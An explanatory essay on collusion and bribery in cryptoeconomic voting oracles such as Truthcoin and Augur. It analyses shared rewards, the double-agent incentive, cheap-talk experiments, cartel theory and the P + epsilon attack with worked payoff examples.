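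Owning part of the oracle makes her more careful. If a false result also reduced the value of her voting coins by £100, the highest risk she would accept would fall to 8.7%. Buterin calls the falling price of the coins only a partial defence. Several voters can also mislead more people in total than any of them intended. If five honest voters each mislead eleven others, 55 people vote for the false answer.

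Besides scruples, the small personal gain discourages honest voters from spreading false rumours. When one of 90 honest voters misleads another, the victim goes from earning £2.22 to losing £10. The voter who misled them gets 14p of that £12.22, and the other 88 honest voters share the rest. The Ethereum Foundation post describes such a gain as a public good, meaning a benefit that goes to everyone whether or not they helped to produce it. People usually supply too little of a public good.

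Buterin proposes a side bet to make the gain private. After voters seal their votes but before they open them, anyone can pick a voter, name an answer X and choose a stake N. Let P be X's final share of the votes. If the chosen voter voted for X, she pays the bettor N(1 − P); otherwise, the bettor pays her NP. If she votes for X with probability p, the bettor's expected gain is N(p − P), so he expects to profit whenever he knows that she is more likely to pick X than voters in general. Someone who has persuaded a voter to choose the false answer in a 90–10 vote can bet £10 on it and collect £9, where the shared reward would have given him £0.14.

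That would make any invitation to collude look much more like a trap. It also has drawbacks, which Buterin admits. A bettor can't expect to profit without inside knowledge, but he can impose a risk on a voter without her consent, and could blackmail her by threatening to do so. Voters who always take a price from the same exchange are easy targets, because anyone watching that exchange can predict their votes.

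### Why no division of the prize is stable

Any 51 voters in the example can take the prize and make the other 49 pay for it. Game theorists call this a majority game, in which more than half of the players, acting together, can seize a fixed reward and divide it among themselves. In *Proof of Stake*, a 2022 collection of his essays, Buterin argues that no outcome of such a game is stable once groups can coordinate. His example has three players, A, B and C, any two of whom can seize the whole prize. The bargaining below assumes a prize of £60.

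| Who teams up | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| A and B | £30 | £30 | nothing |
| A and C | £40 | nothing | £20 |
| B and C | nothing | £20 | £40 |

A, B and C start by splitting £60 equally. A and B then team up against C and take half each. C has nothing, so she offers A £40 to change partners and is happy with the remaining £20. Now B has nothing, and he makes C the same offer.

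No split would have ended the bargaining. A stable split has to give every pair at least £60, because a pair that gets less can take the £60 for itself. So if the players' shares are a, b and c, then a + b, b + c and a + c must each be at least 60. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 180, so the players would need at least £90 between them, but they have only £60. The core of a game is the set of splits that no group can improve on by acting on its own, and here the core is empty.

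The oracle with 100 voters has an empty core for the same reason. Any 51 voters who vote together collect the £100 pot and £490 in lost deposits, or £590 in total. All 100 voters together have only £100 to share, so however they share it, the 51 with the smallest shares get at most £51 between them, and they could get £590 by outvoting the rest.

If voters instead receive a fixed reward of £1 each, 51 voters acting together earn £51, which they already get when everyone votes the same way. Equal pay is then in the core. So the shared reward, which Sztorc meant to set voters against each other, also gives any 51 of them a reason to collude against the other 49.

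That argument for fixed rewards isn't decisive, because it leaves out money from outside the oracle. If Arthur will pay up to £1,000 for a false report that Britain voted to remain, any 51 voters can sell him that report, and the oracle with fixed rewards becomes a majority game too. Buterin's two general solutions are to use only games in which collusion isn't profitable, or to make collusion harder. An oracle that decides where large sums go can hardly rely on the first.

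Because the core is empty, neither a cartel nor an honest majority is stable. Suppose 51 voters have agreed on the false answer and expect £11.57 each, while the 49 honest voters expect to lose £10 each. The honest voters can offer two cartel members £50 apiece to vote honestly. The truth then wins by 51 to 49, and after paying the two defectors out of the £590, the honest voters have £490 left, or £10 each. Everybody in the new majority is better off. But the 49 remaining cartel members now face a loss, and they can make two members of the new majority a similar offer. This bidding goes on until the vote closes and favours neither answer.

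In practice, people have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. The obstacles to collusion in *Coordination, Good and Bad* include partners who demand concessions until the talks stall, and the risk that somebody refuses and blows the whistle. In the example, every member of a 51-person cartel can hold out for a larger share, because one departure turns a 51–49 win into a tie. Nine spare members would remove that power, but they would also cut each member's pay from £11.57 to £8.33.

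### Agreements that nobody wants to break

The bidding above assumes that voters keep their bargains. If they can talk but can't make binding agreements, a cartel will last only if its members still prefer to stick to the plan after agreeing to it. Nash equilibrium is a weak guide here because it covers only one voter deviating at a time.

Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, from 1959, goes to the other extreme and requires that no group of any size can gain by changing its votes together. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider that too strict, because it rejects an agreement even if the rival plan that defeats it would itself fail. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) offers an intermediate test for people who can discuss their plans freely but can't commit to them. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group can gain by a self-enforcing joint deviation,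 meaning one where no smaller group of the deviators could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation.

Suppose 100 voters all plan to tell the truth and earn £1 each. Fifty-one of them secretly agree to switch to the false answer, which would pay them £11.57 each. To test whether they would keep to the agreement, we assume that a tied vote returns the deposits and splits the pot equally.

- If one of the 51 goes back to the truth, the vote is tied and she gets £1.
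- If two go back, the truth wins with 51 votes and they earn £11.57 each, exactly what they would have earned by lying.
- If more than two go back, the honest majority is larger and they earn less than that.

No group inside the cartel can do better by leaving, so the cartel's plan is self-enforcing and unanimous honesty is not coalition-proof. Unanimous lying is not coalition-proof either, since 51 of the liars could gain by switching to the truth. A divided vote also fails, because a minority voter would do better by joining the majority. Under the shared reward, no pattern of votes is coalition-proof, at least if nobody votes at random.

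With a fixed reward of £1, both unanimous votes pass, and they also pass Aumann's stricter test because no group can earn more than £1 per member. This simpler rule therefore makes it harder for voters to overturn an established consensus, whether it is honest or false.

Only a cartel of 51 is self-enforcing. In a cartel of 60, eleven members could join the 40 honest voters and earn £11.57 each, up from £8.33. The political scientist William Riker similarly concluded in 1962 that rational politicians build coalitions just large enough to win.

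A cartel that small has to keep its plan secret. Any of the 49 outsiders who learns of it will want to vote for the false answer too, since the 52nd liar earns £11.15 and an honest voter loses £10. If all of them find out, everybody lies and the cartel's members are back to £1 each. The cartel also needs every vote its members promised, because any two of them can vote honestly and still earn £11.57 each, while the other 49 lose £10 each.

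## Lying to the coordinator: the double-agent incentive

Two members of that cartel who plan to vote honestly have good reason to hide this, because they lose their gain if the other 49 find out and vote honestly too. Sztorc calls this the double-agent incentive, and Kauri summarizes it as a reason for voters to falsely claim that they intend to attack.

Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues borrow the term for Witnet and claim rather more for it. If somebody outside the network tries to coordinate the voters, they write, the incentive "guarantees" that voters would "prefer to lie to the coordinator and still perform their tasks honestly". The same paper says that incentives like these often work only if voters can't identify each other, can't communicate and can't prove how they voted. (A coordinator who can reach every voter can also carry messages between them, so anybody who needs the double-agent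 argument has probably lost one of those conditions already.)

### The argument in four premises

Neither Sztorc's summary nor Witnet's paper sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need four premises.

1. Voters in the majority share the pot and the minority's lost deposits, so each of them earns more when other voters pick the losing side.
2. The voter expects the true answer to win.
3. Nothing binds her to vote as she has promised.
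4. The coordinator knows all of this.

Premises 2 and 3 explain why she votes honestly, since a voter who expects the truth to win does best by voting for it, whether the reward is fixed or shared. Premise 1 explains why she promises to lie instead of refusing. Suppose a coordinator asks for her help, and she guesses that ten other recruits will really lie. If she refuses and he gives up, all 100 voters tell the truth and she earns £1. If she agrees and the ten go ahead, she is one of 90 honest voters and earns £2.22. Under a fixed reward of £1, she would earn £1 in both cases and gain nothing by deceiving him unless he was paying her.

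Premise 4 is supposed to stop the coordinator from trying. In Kauri's version, attackers can never be sure how many voters they control. A coordinator who sees that recruits profit from making and breaking promises has no reason to spend time or money collecting them.

But a double agent profits only if some other recruits are sincere. If all 51 recruits are double agents, there are 100 honest votes and everybody earns £1, the same as if they had ignored the coordinator. The cartel still fails in that case, so the conclusion largely holds, but the incentive is stronger when some recruits are sincere than when they all know Sztorc's argument.

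Premise 3 describes a situation like an ordinary election with a secret ballot, where a voter can drink a vote buyer's beer and then vote as she likes, as Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) puts it. The premise fails if the voter can prove how she voted, or lock up money that she loses by changing her mind.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which is also what the coordinator is trying to change. A voter who thinks the truth will win will vote for it, but the argument gives her no reason to keep thinking so after 70 people have promised to vote the other way. Buterin wrote in January 2015 that designs like Truthcoin rest on a "new and untested" assumption, that people will act honestly because they expect others to. The double-agent argument can't be used to defend that assumption because it starts from it.

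### When a recruit should keep her promise

The recruit's choice depends on how likely she thinks the cartel is to win. Here q is the probability that the false answer wins (in the first payoff table it was the probability of an honest majority). Let G_F be each majority voter's gain if the false answer wins, G_T the gain if the true answer wins, and d the deposit that a minority voter loses.

| | The false answer wins | The true answer wins |
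|---|---|---|
| **She votes for the false answer** | G_F | −d |
| **She votes for the true answer** | −d | G_T |

Lying earns her qG_F − (1 − q)d on average, and honesty earns her (1 − q)G_T − qd. Lying is better when

q(G_F + d) > (1 − q)(G_T + d).

This ignores the small chance that her own vote decides the outcome. If the two gains are equal, as they are under a fixed reward, the threshold is one half, as before.

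With a shared reward the gains are usually unequal. In the example with 100 voters, the gain plus the deposit comes to 1100/h for a majority of h. If she expects h_F voters in the majority when the lie succeeds and h_T when it fails, the rule becomes

q > h_F / (h_F + h_T).

Suppose she thinks that the plan will either narrowly succeed, with 55 false votes, or fail badly, with 90 honest ones. Then she should lie if q is above 55/145, or 38%. She should do so even when the truth is somewhat more likely to win, because voting with the winning side would pay her £10 if the cartel won narrowly and only £2.22 if the truth won by a landslide. If instead she expects either a unanimous lie or a narrow defeat by 55 honest votes, she should lie only if q is above 100/155, or 65%.

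So the shared reward pushes recruits towards whichever side would win by less, which isn't always the honest side. A coordinator who understands this will tell his recruits that he is aiming for a narrow win, and that if the plan fails, almost nobody will have voted for the lie.

### The false recruiter

The Ethereum Foundation post on Sztorc's scheme describes a different kind of double agent, who writes to the other voters that the answer is really A but that everyone should vote B. He plans to vote A himself, and he wants a few percent of them to vote B so that he can get a share of their deposits.

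A voter who receives such a message has to ask whether the sender means it. Let s be the probability that he is setting a trap, in which case the false answer will lose, and let c be the probability that it would win if he were sincere. Then

q = (1 − s)c.

If a plan has a 70% chance of working with a sincere coordinator, and a voter thinks there is a 30% chance of a trap, the plan's overall chance of success, q, is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That is just low enough to keep her honest if she expects a close vote whether the plan succeeds or fails. Under the same assumption, she stays honest whenever s, the chance she gives to a trap, is above 1 − 1/(2c), where c is the plan's chance of working with a sincere coordinator. Even if the plan is certain to work with a sincere coordinator, she stays honest if she thinks a trap is more likely than not.

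Suspicion also lowers c, because she knows the other recruits received the same message and have the same doubts. Suppose 70 of the 100 voters have promised to vote falsely, the other 30 vote honestly, and each recruit decides independently whether to keep her promise.

| Chance that each recruit keeps her promise | Chance that the false answer wins |
|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 75% | 71% |
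| 70% | 35% |
| 60% | 2% |

If the recruits become slightly more suspicious and keep their promises 70% of the time instead of 80%, the cartel goes from an almost certain win to a probable defeat. Recruits who work this out will leave as well, and the cartel collapses. But if recruits trust each other a little more, the cartel becomes very likely to win, and a double agent in it can expect to lose her £10 deposit. Either outcome can happen when everyone is rational.

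Under a fixed reward, the sender of the message has much less reason to set a trap. He earns £1 if he votes with the majority, whether he has fooled ten people or none, and he risks losing if too many believe him. A recruit can therefore guess that the sender is probably sincere, perhaps because he has a bet on B. The real advantage of the shared reward is that it makes an invitation to lie harder to believe.

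### What a promise tells the listener

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and bind nobody. Such statements can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that was too hard for her, the employer can believe her when she says her ability is high, because she would only say so if it were true. Farrell and Rabin call such a claim self-signalling. If she wants the harder job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

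In 1990 Robert Aumann, who also defined the strong equilibrium, asked this question about promises of what a person will do. In his game, two players each choose A or B. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | The other plays A | The other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **She plays B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both players prefer the outcome where each plays B and gets 9, and neither would then gain by switching. But B is risky, because a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. Suppose they agree beforehand to play B. A player who intends to keep the agreement wants the other to choose B, since she then gets 9 instead of 0. A player who intends to break it and play A also wants the other to choose B, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. Each player would make the agreement either way, so Aumann concluded that it "conveys no information about what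 the players will do".

An invitation to lie to an oracle with a shared reward is not self-signalling either. A sincere recruiter wants others to vote falsely because he needs their votes, and a false recruiter does too, because he wants their deposits. With a fixed reward, the false recruiter no longer has this motive, so the invitation becomes self-signalling, or close to it.

Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that the players would reach 9, 9 anyway. The case for their view is that a speaker who expects the other player to believe her promise and choose B does best by choosing B too. Similarly, if 60 people in a cartel with votes to spare believe each other's promises and act on them, any one of them would lose money by voting honestly.

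### What people did with such promises

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 people, nearly all students, at a university in Barcelona. They played ten rounds each with anonymous partners who changed at random. In each pair, one player marked a slip saying whether she intended to play A or B, the other read it, and then both chose. The payoffs followed Aumann's pattern. Both players got 90 if they both chose B and 70 if they both chose A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A got 80 and the player who chose B got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version.

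Senders promised to choose B in 315 of 330 rounds. They kept the promise 94% of the time, receivers believed it just as often, and both players chose B in 282 of the 315 cases. Without messages, only 29% to 40% of choices were B. The risk to the player left alone made no real difference to whether promises worked, even when that player could end up with 0 instead of 50.

Charness also ran a version in which breaking the promise always earned more. A player who chose A against B now got 120, instead of the 90 for keeping the promise. Senders still promised B 79% of the time, but they kept only 12% of those promises, and receivers responded with B only 10% of the time. So the students were quite willing to lie. They kept their promises in the other games because, if the partner believed them, keeping the promise earned 90 and breaking it earned 80.

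A recruit profits from betraying a cartel only if the cartel is going to lose. If it wins without her, she forfeits her deposit. Her situation is therefore much closer to the game in which people kept 94% of their promises than to the one in which they kept 12%, though defenders of the double-agent argument tend to describe her as if she were playing the second.

A cartel's size creates a difficulty that a pair of students doesn't have. If each member of a 51-person cartel keeps her promise 94% of the time, the chance that all the other 50 do so is about 4.5%. But the coordinator can fix this by recruiting more people. With 60 recruits and the same rate, the false answer wins more than 99% of the time, and each liar can still expect to make about £9.

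The rate is uncertain. Charness reports a similar 1997 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. Betraying a partner who chose B earned a player 900, while also choosing B earned 1,000. After both players had announced B, they chose it only half the time. At that rate, a coordinator who signed up all 100 voters would get 50 false votes on average, which is a tie. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much, and neither rate can be assumed to hold for strangers voting with their own money.

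The order of choice and message also matters. In a separate treatment, Charness made senders choose before they wrote their message, and behaviour moved towards Aumann's prediction and became hard to predict. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that this would happen, because a speaker who has already chosen thinks only about what she wants the listener to do. In an oracle with commit-reveal, a voter who seals an honest vote and then invites others to lie is in this position. A sensible recruit would ask the coordinator to make his pitch before anyone votes, but still could not check whether he had already decided how to vote.

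### Secret cheating in price cartels

Sellers who fix prices have the same problem of trust, and economists have studied it for much longer. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main threat to a price agreement is a member who secretly undercuts it. Suppose two sellers can each make a product for £5 and agree to charge £10 to 100 customers. If they split the customers equally, each makes £250. If one secretly charges £9 and takes all the customers, that seller makes £400 and the other makes nothing. If both charge £9, each makes £200. Each seller therefore makes more by undercutting, whether or not the other does.

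The failure of price cartels is evidence for the double-agent incentive only if a voter expects enough others to cheat with her. A seller profits by cheating on a working cartel, but a voter who cheats on a cartel with a few votes to spare ends up in the minority.

Stigler also asked when a cartel can catch cheats. He thought that sealed bids for government contracts were close to ideal for colluding sellers, because officials open them in public and read out who bid what. Commit-reveal voting ends in much the same way. Nobody can see how a recruit has voted until the deadline, but afterwards every vote appears on a public ledger next to the account that cast it. A coordinator who knows which accounts belong to his recruits will know within minutes who betrayed him. By then he can't change the result, but he can take the betrayal into account in any later dealings with them.

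### Leniency and rewards for informers

Competition authorities try to make cartel members distrust each other. Under US policy since 1993, a company automatically escapes prosecution if it is the first in a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation starts, and the others face the fines. Many other countries have similar leniency programmes. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

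Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo tested how well this works in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). Participants in Stockholm and Rome played as pairs of competing sellers over repeated rounds, and could discuss prices with each other at the risk of a fine. Depending on the session, a participant who reported the cartel also had to pay the fine, escaped it, or received a reward.

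Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but the surviving cartels charged higher prices. Participants were willing to report a partner who had cheated on the agreement even though they had to pay the fine themselves, so cartels could use the law to punish traitors. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone but made those that did form more stable. Participants reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when there were rewards for reporting. Barring the ringleader from leniency did not change how many cartels formed, but it raised prices.

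This is encouraging for Sztorc's rule in one respect, because a shared reward pays people for turning against a cartel, using money from its members' deposits, and rewards were the treatment that worked. But in the experiment a report always counted, because the experimenters knew who had colluded. In an oracle, an honest vote counts as a report only if the majority agrees with it. If 60 of 100 voters lie, the 40 who vote honestly lose their deposits.

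### The traitor's contract

The fullest attempt to build a double agent into a contract comes from cloud computing. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client who lacks the resources to check a long computation and so pays two providers to do it and compares their answers. If the providers agree to send the same made-up answer, they save the cost of the work and the client suspects nothing.

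Their first remedy is the Prisoner's contract. Each provider puts down a deposit. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the computation. The provider who sent the wrong answer loses its deposit, and the other one gets what is left of it after the third party's fee. Dong and colleagues prove that both providers will be honest if the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the fee.

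Suppose the client pays each provider £10, the work costs £6, the third party charges £25 and the deposit is £40. Two honest providers make £4 each, and two colluding ones make £10 each. But a provider that agrees to collude and then sends the right answer makes £19, and its partner loses £40. Each provider can expect the other to do this, so neither colludes.

But the providers can write a contract too. In the Colluder's contract, the provider that proposes the fraud (the ringleader) pays the other a small bribe, say £2. Both also put down a second deposit, say £60, and a provider that sends the right answer forfeits its deposit to the other. A traitor now loses £41 overall, while a provider that sticks to the plan makes £8 or £12. Premise 3 no longer holds, and Dong and colleagues prove that collusion becomes the only equilibrium.

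Offering the traitor a bigger reward would start a bidding war, since the providers could respond with a bigger second deposit. The Traitor's contract avoids this by letting the traitor stay in the cartel.

- The informer waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract, and then reports the plan to the client before signing it too.
- It sends the agreed false answer under the original contract, so it hasn't broken its promise to the ringleader and keeps its second deposit.
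- It sends the right answer to the client separately, under the Traitor's contract.
- The third party finds that both providers cheated, and both lose their £40. The client then refunds the informer's loss and pays it the reward that an honest provider would have earned.

| | Ringleader | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute honestly | £4 | £4 |
| Both send the false answer, with no contract between them | £10 | £10 |
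| The other provider sends the right answer, with no contract between them | −£40 | £19 |
| Both send the false answer under the Colluder's contract | £8 | £12 |
| The other provider sends the right answer under the Colluder's contract | £20 | −£41 |
| The other provider sends the false answer and informs the client | −£42 | £21 |

The last row makes informing more attractive than colluding, and the ringleader would lose £42 instead of making £4 by doing the work. So neither provider proposes a fraud, and the client never needs the third party. An informer that invents a conspiracy has to pay the third party's £25 fee. Only the first provider to report can get the deal, because forgiving both conspirators would be too generous. The client never pays more than it would for two honest providers, and its total bill in this example is £10 if a provider informs.

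Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum and found that the transaction fees were less than a dollar each. The clever design answers the objection that recruits can bind themselves, because it lets a traitor betray the coordinator without breaking her promise to him.

The double-agent incentive depends on a third party who can establish the right answer independently. Dong and colleagues point out that the threat of this check is enough to keep the providers honest. An oracle that pays voters for agreeing with each other has no such third party. If a cartel controls 60 of the 100 votes, an informer can tell the contract that the answer is false, but the contract will check the claim by asking the same voters. Truthcoin's miner veto could partly fill this role if the miners know the answer and haven't joined the cartel. The proofs also assume that no outsider pays for a false result.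 Dong and colleagues suggest covering outside bribes with a larger deposit, but an oracle would have to know how much money depended on the answer, and anyone can increase that amount by placing another bet.

### Cartels that meet again

The analysis so far treats the vote as a single event. But voters in Truthcoin or Augur face each other repeatedly, and a member who betrays the cartel may later be shut out of it. Game theorists have long known that this threat can sustain agreements that would collapse in a single round, as long as the members care enough about the future and find out who cheated.

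Take the cartel of 51 and the bidding described earlier, in which the honest voters offer two members £50 each to switch. Suppose a member who accepts can never return, and that the cartel falls apart and everybody is honest from then on, so she earns £1 per ballot. If she refuses, she earns £11.57 on this ballot and on every later one. Let δ be the chance that the cartel will still be running at the next ballot. She refuses the £50 if

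11.57 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + δ / (1 − δ),

which works out at δ of at least 78%. A cartel of friends, or of people who know where each other live, might well manage that.

The calculation favours the cartel because it assumes that the 49 losers keep voting and losing £10 each, when they would probably leave or join the cartel. If they left after the first ballot, the 51 would have no deposits to collect and would get only £1.96 each from the £100 pot. A member should then take the £50 unless she is about 98% sure that the cartel will survive to the next ballot. Shared rewards are a poor long-term income for a cartel, and one that lasts will probably depend on money from people with bets, like Arthur.

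A coordinator also has as much trouble as an oracle punishing people who can easily return under a new name. A traitor in Truthcoin can move her VoteCoins to another account, so the coordinator can threaten her only if he knows who she is. This is why Witnet is meant to keep voters from identifying each other, though anonymity won't help much if the cartel's members recruited each other in person.

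Repeated interaction can also help the oracle. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* proposes a design in which the people who ask the questions can punish reporters on later questions for having lied on earlier ones. It claims that, under a condition on the economics, reporters will stay honest even if they all cooperate with each other. They could still make the oracle give a false answer, but they would lose their future fees. The design therefore relies on customers noticing the lie and being willing to punish it, rather than on recruits distrusting each other.

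The argument assumes that the double agent is a stranger who cares only about her pay, so friendship weakens it more directly than any calculation about future ballots. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory predicts, and Charness's students behaved that way whenever honesty did not cost them too much. In the extreme case, the cartel has only one member. Somebody who owns 51 of the 100 voting shares, under any number of names, has nobody to recruit or be betrayed by, so the double-agent incentive has no effect on him.

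## Bribes that are owed only if they fail

The double-agent incentive depends on a recruit losing money if she keeps her promise to lie and the truth wins. A briber can cover that loss by promising each voter that if she votes for the false answer and it loses, he will pay her slightly more than she would have earned by voting honestly. If the false answer wins, he owes her nothing.

The computer scientist Andrew Miller came up with this idea in January 2015, and Buterin published it later that month. P is the reward for agreeing with the majority, and ε (epsilon) is a small extra sum. The promise changes one cell of the first payoff table.

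| | She votes for the true answer | She votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote for the true answer** | P | P + ε |
| **Most others vote for the false answer** | 0 | P |

Suppose P is £10 and ε is a penny. A voter who expects an honest majority earns £10 by joining it and £10.01 by voting against it. A voter who expects a dishonest majority earns £10 by joining it and nothing by telling the truth. Lying pays more either way, so it is the dominant strategy. If everyone lies, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Buterin notes that voters can all be certain the attack will fail and still do best by supporting it, because the briber carries the risk of failure.

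The double agent betrays her coordinator because she expects the truth to win. Under this bribe, the same expectation gives her a reason to lie, since she collects the extra penny only if the truth wins. Fear of a trap no longer helps the oracle either, because a false recruiter who wants a share of other people's deposits would owe each voter he fooled far more than he gained from her.

The voters must believe that the briber will pay. Buterin suggests that the briber could lock the money in a contract, use a trusted escrow agent or stake their own reputation.

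The table also leaves out the case where a voter's own vote decides the result. In *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, DanielVarga (2015) described a version with 99 players, who each earn 10 for agreeing with the majority and lose 1 if the attack succeeds. A commenter noticed that 50 honest voters and 49 liars would also be a Nash equilibrium. Each honest voter is decisive, so switching would make the attack succeed and cut her pay from 10 to 9. Buterin replied that such a fine balance couldn't last in a large crowd, where people get confused and make mistakes, and that he prefers to assume nobody is ever decisive. That assumption seems reasonable for ten thousand voters but not for a panel of three.

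### Buying a committee for pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) had already described a closely related bribe, showing that an outsider can control a committee's decisions at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

In an example from Dal Bó's 2004 working paper, three neighbours own a green area together, and a developer who plans to cover it with houses offers them a very low price. Suppose the sale would leave each neighbour £10,000 worse off. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus £10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. If the other two neighbours agree, a neighbour's vote changes nothing, so he may as well take the penny. If they disagree, his vote decides, and the developer covers his loss. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for the low price he offered plus three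 pennies in bribes.

The neighbours lose £30,000 between them, even if the developer gains only £1,000. A single owner would have refused anything under £10,000. The result holds for committees of any size and for any majority rule except unanimity, which makes every yes vote decisive.

The developer promises to compensate each neighbour for having caused the bad decision, and Miller's briber promises to compensate each voter for having backed the losing side. Both promises influence votes in a way that prevents the outcome in which payment would be owed.

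Dal Bó also worked out what would make the bribes expensive again. If the developer can see the result but not the individual votes, he has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, which costs him £20,000. If each neighbour also loses something personally by voting yes, whatever the result, the developer has to cover that loss too. A loss worth £200 to each would raise his bill from three pennies to about £600.

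Voters lose their deposits only if they end up in the minority, so lying doesn't cost them the deposit when everybody lies. A bad conscience would still trouble them, but it has to be strong to keep them honest. With 100 voters, a £100 pot and £10 deposits, a voter who tells the truth while the other 99 lie loses £10, and she would have gained £1 by joining them. She will therefore tell the truth only if she would give up more than £11 to avoid lying.

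### What the briber must hold ready

The briber pays nothing if the bribe works, but he has to show that he could pay if it failed. He would owe the most after a narrow defeat, with 49 of the 100 voters on his side.

With a fixed reward of £1 and no deposit, the briber would owe each of the 49 liars a little over £1, so he needs about £49. With the shared pot and deposits, each honest voter gains £11.57 in a 51–49 vote and each liar loses £10, so he has to promise each liar more than £21.57, or about £1,057 in total. He could promise slightly less than this, because a liar who switched would be the 52nd honest voter and earn only £11.15. The £1,057 is 49/51 of the £100 pot and £1,000 in deposits combined. This proportion doesn't depend on the size of the deposits, so with deposits of £100 he would need about £9,700.

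Buterin accepts that the attack still works against deposits, but only somebody with the capital for a 51% attack can launch it. He writes that we can perhaps assume no attackers of that size exist. But the briber only has to hold the money. If he locks up £1,057 for a week and could have earned 5% a year on it elsewhere, a successful attack costs him about £1.

The chance of failure deters Arthur. Suppose he would gain £1,000 from a false report about the referendum, and a narrow defeat would cost him £1,057. The attack is worth trying if he thinks its chance of success is more than about 51%, since 1,057/(1,000 + 1,057) ≈ 0.51. If only ten voters would take the bribe, a failed attempt would cost him £216, so he could accept much worse odds, but he would also be much more likely to fail.

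A briber who can't cover the full amount still makes lying more attractive. Suppose a voter expects a close result whichever side wins, and the briber promises b if the lie fails. The earlier rule for when a recruit should keep her promise becomes

q > (21.57 − b) / (43.14 − b),

where q is the chance that the false answer wins.

| Promised if the lie fails | She lies if she gives it at least this chance |
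|---|---|
| nothing | 50% |
| £10 | 35% |
| £20 | 7% |
| over £21.57 | any chance at all |

So deposits raise the price of certainty, but a half-funded bribe can still tip voters who already have doubts about each other.

Buterin noticed that Bitcoin has the same weakness. A miner earned 25 bitcoins for extending the version of the ledger that prevailed and nothing for extending a rival one. An attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoins to anybody who extended his version, but only if it lost. Miners put down no deposits, so the attacker would need to cover only the rewards for as long as the rival version lasted. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived, perhaps because attackers couldn't be sure that enough miners would take the money. He thought that voting oracles might survive for the same reason.

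### Letting the next vote decide the rewards

As a repair, Buterin considers separating the result of a vote from the payment for it, so that voters in each round decide who deserves a reward for the previous round. By default, they reward people who voted correctly both on the facts and on the rewards for the round before. A briber who captures one round then gains little, because the next round can refuse to pay the people who helped him. He would have to promise bribes for every future round as well.

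The flaw is that the chain also works backwards. Suppose the briber openly buys a majority in some distant round and pays whatever the outcome. Voters in the round before it then expect to be rewarded in the captured round for siding with him, so they do. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present one. Buterin concludes that corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

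The sum the briber must promise is finite, because money in the distant future is worth less today. It is roughly the reward for one round divided by the interest rate per round. With a reward of £1 and interest of 0.1% per round, that is £1,000 per voter. A deposit of £1,000 would achieve the same thing and is much simpler to build.

### Voting 51 to 49 on purpose

Voters can exploit the briber's promise. In the example, if exactly 49 of them vote for the false answer, the truth wins and the briber has to pay. The 51 honest voters gain £11.57 each, and the 49 liars lose their £10 deposits but collect slightly more than £21.57 each, so everybody gains at least £11.57. If they all took the bribe and lied, the false answer would win and they would get £1 each. Buterin calls a plan of this kind counter-coordination.

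Voters could try to do this by voting at random. If each of them votes for the truth with a probability of 60%, about 40 will collect the bribe and the false answer will win only about 2% of the time. Lowering that probability to 51% would earn them more in bribes whenever the truth won, but the false answer would win about 38% of the time, so they would collect fewer bribes on average.

But no individual wants to stick to such odds, because her expected pay is almost linear in her probability of lying. If lying pays better than honesty, lying 60% of the time pays better than lying 40% of the time, and lying every time pays best. Buterin expects everyone to reason this way, so the plan collapses and the briber wins without paying.

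On the LessWrong thread, Buterin agreed that "superrational" voters would keep to the near-even split. Superrational players assume that people facing the same problem will reason the same way, so each chooses the rule she would want everyone to follow. DanielVarga thought this assumption was plausible here because the trick is easy to see through, but admitted that real players know little about how the others reason.

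Voters could also assign the roles by name, with 51 told to be honest and 49 told to lie. If the briber owes nothing after a tie, none of them gains by switching sides, since any of the 51 who did so would cause a tie and cut her pay from £11.57 to £1. But the split must be exact, because with 52 honest voters, each of them would gain by being the one who switches. Safer versions need a contract that takes money from anyone who abandons their role, and voters who can write such contracts can also use them to form a cartel.

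### When the other side bids too

Arthur's gain would be Beatrix's loss, so she has a reason to make the same promise in favour of the truth. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes the strange auction that results. The winner gets the outcome he wanted and pays nothing, however high the bid, while the loser may have to pay almost half the voters the amount promised.

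Voters earn most by backing the side that loses, because each bribe is owed only if its side fails. Suppose the oracle pays a fixed reward of £1. Arthur promises voters for the false answer another £30 if it loses, and Beatrix promises voters for the truth another £20 if it loses. The post suggests that each voter picks the side with the higher bribe, H, with probability H/(L + H), where L is the lower bribe. That would be 60% for Arthur's side.

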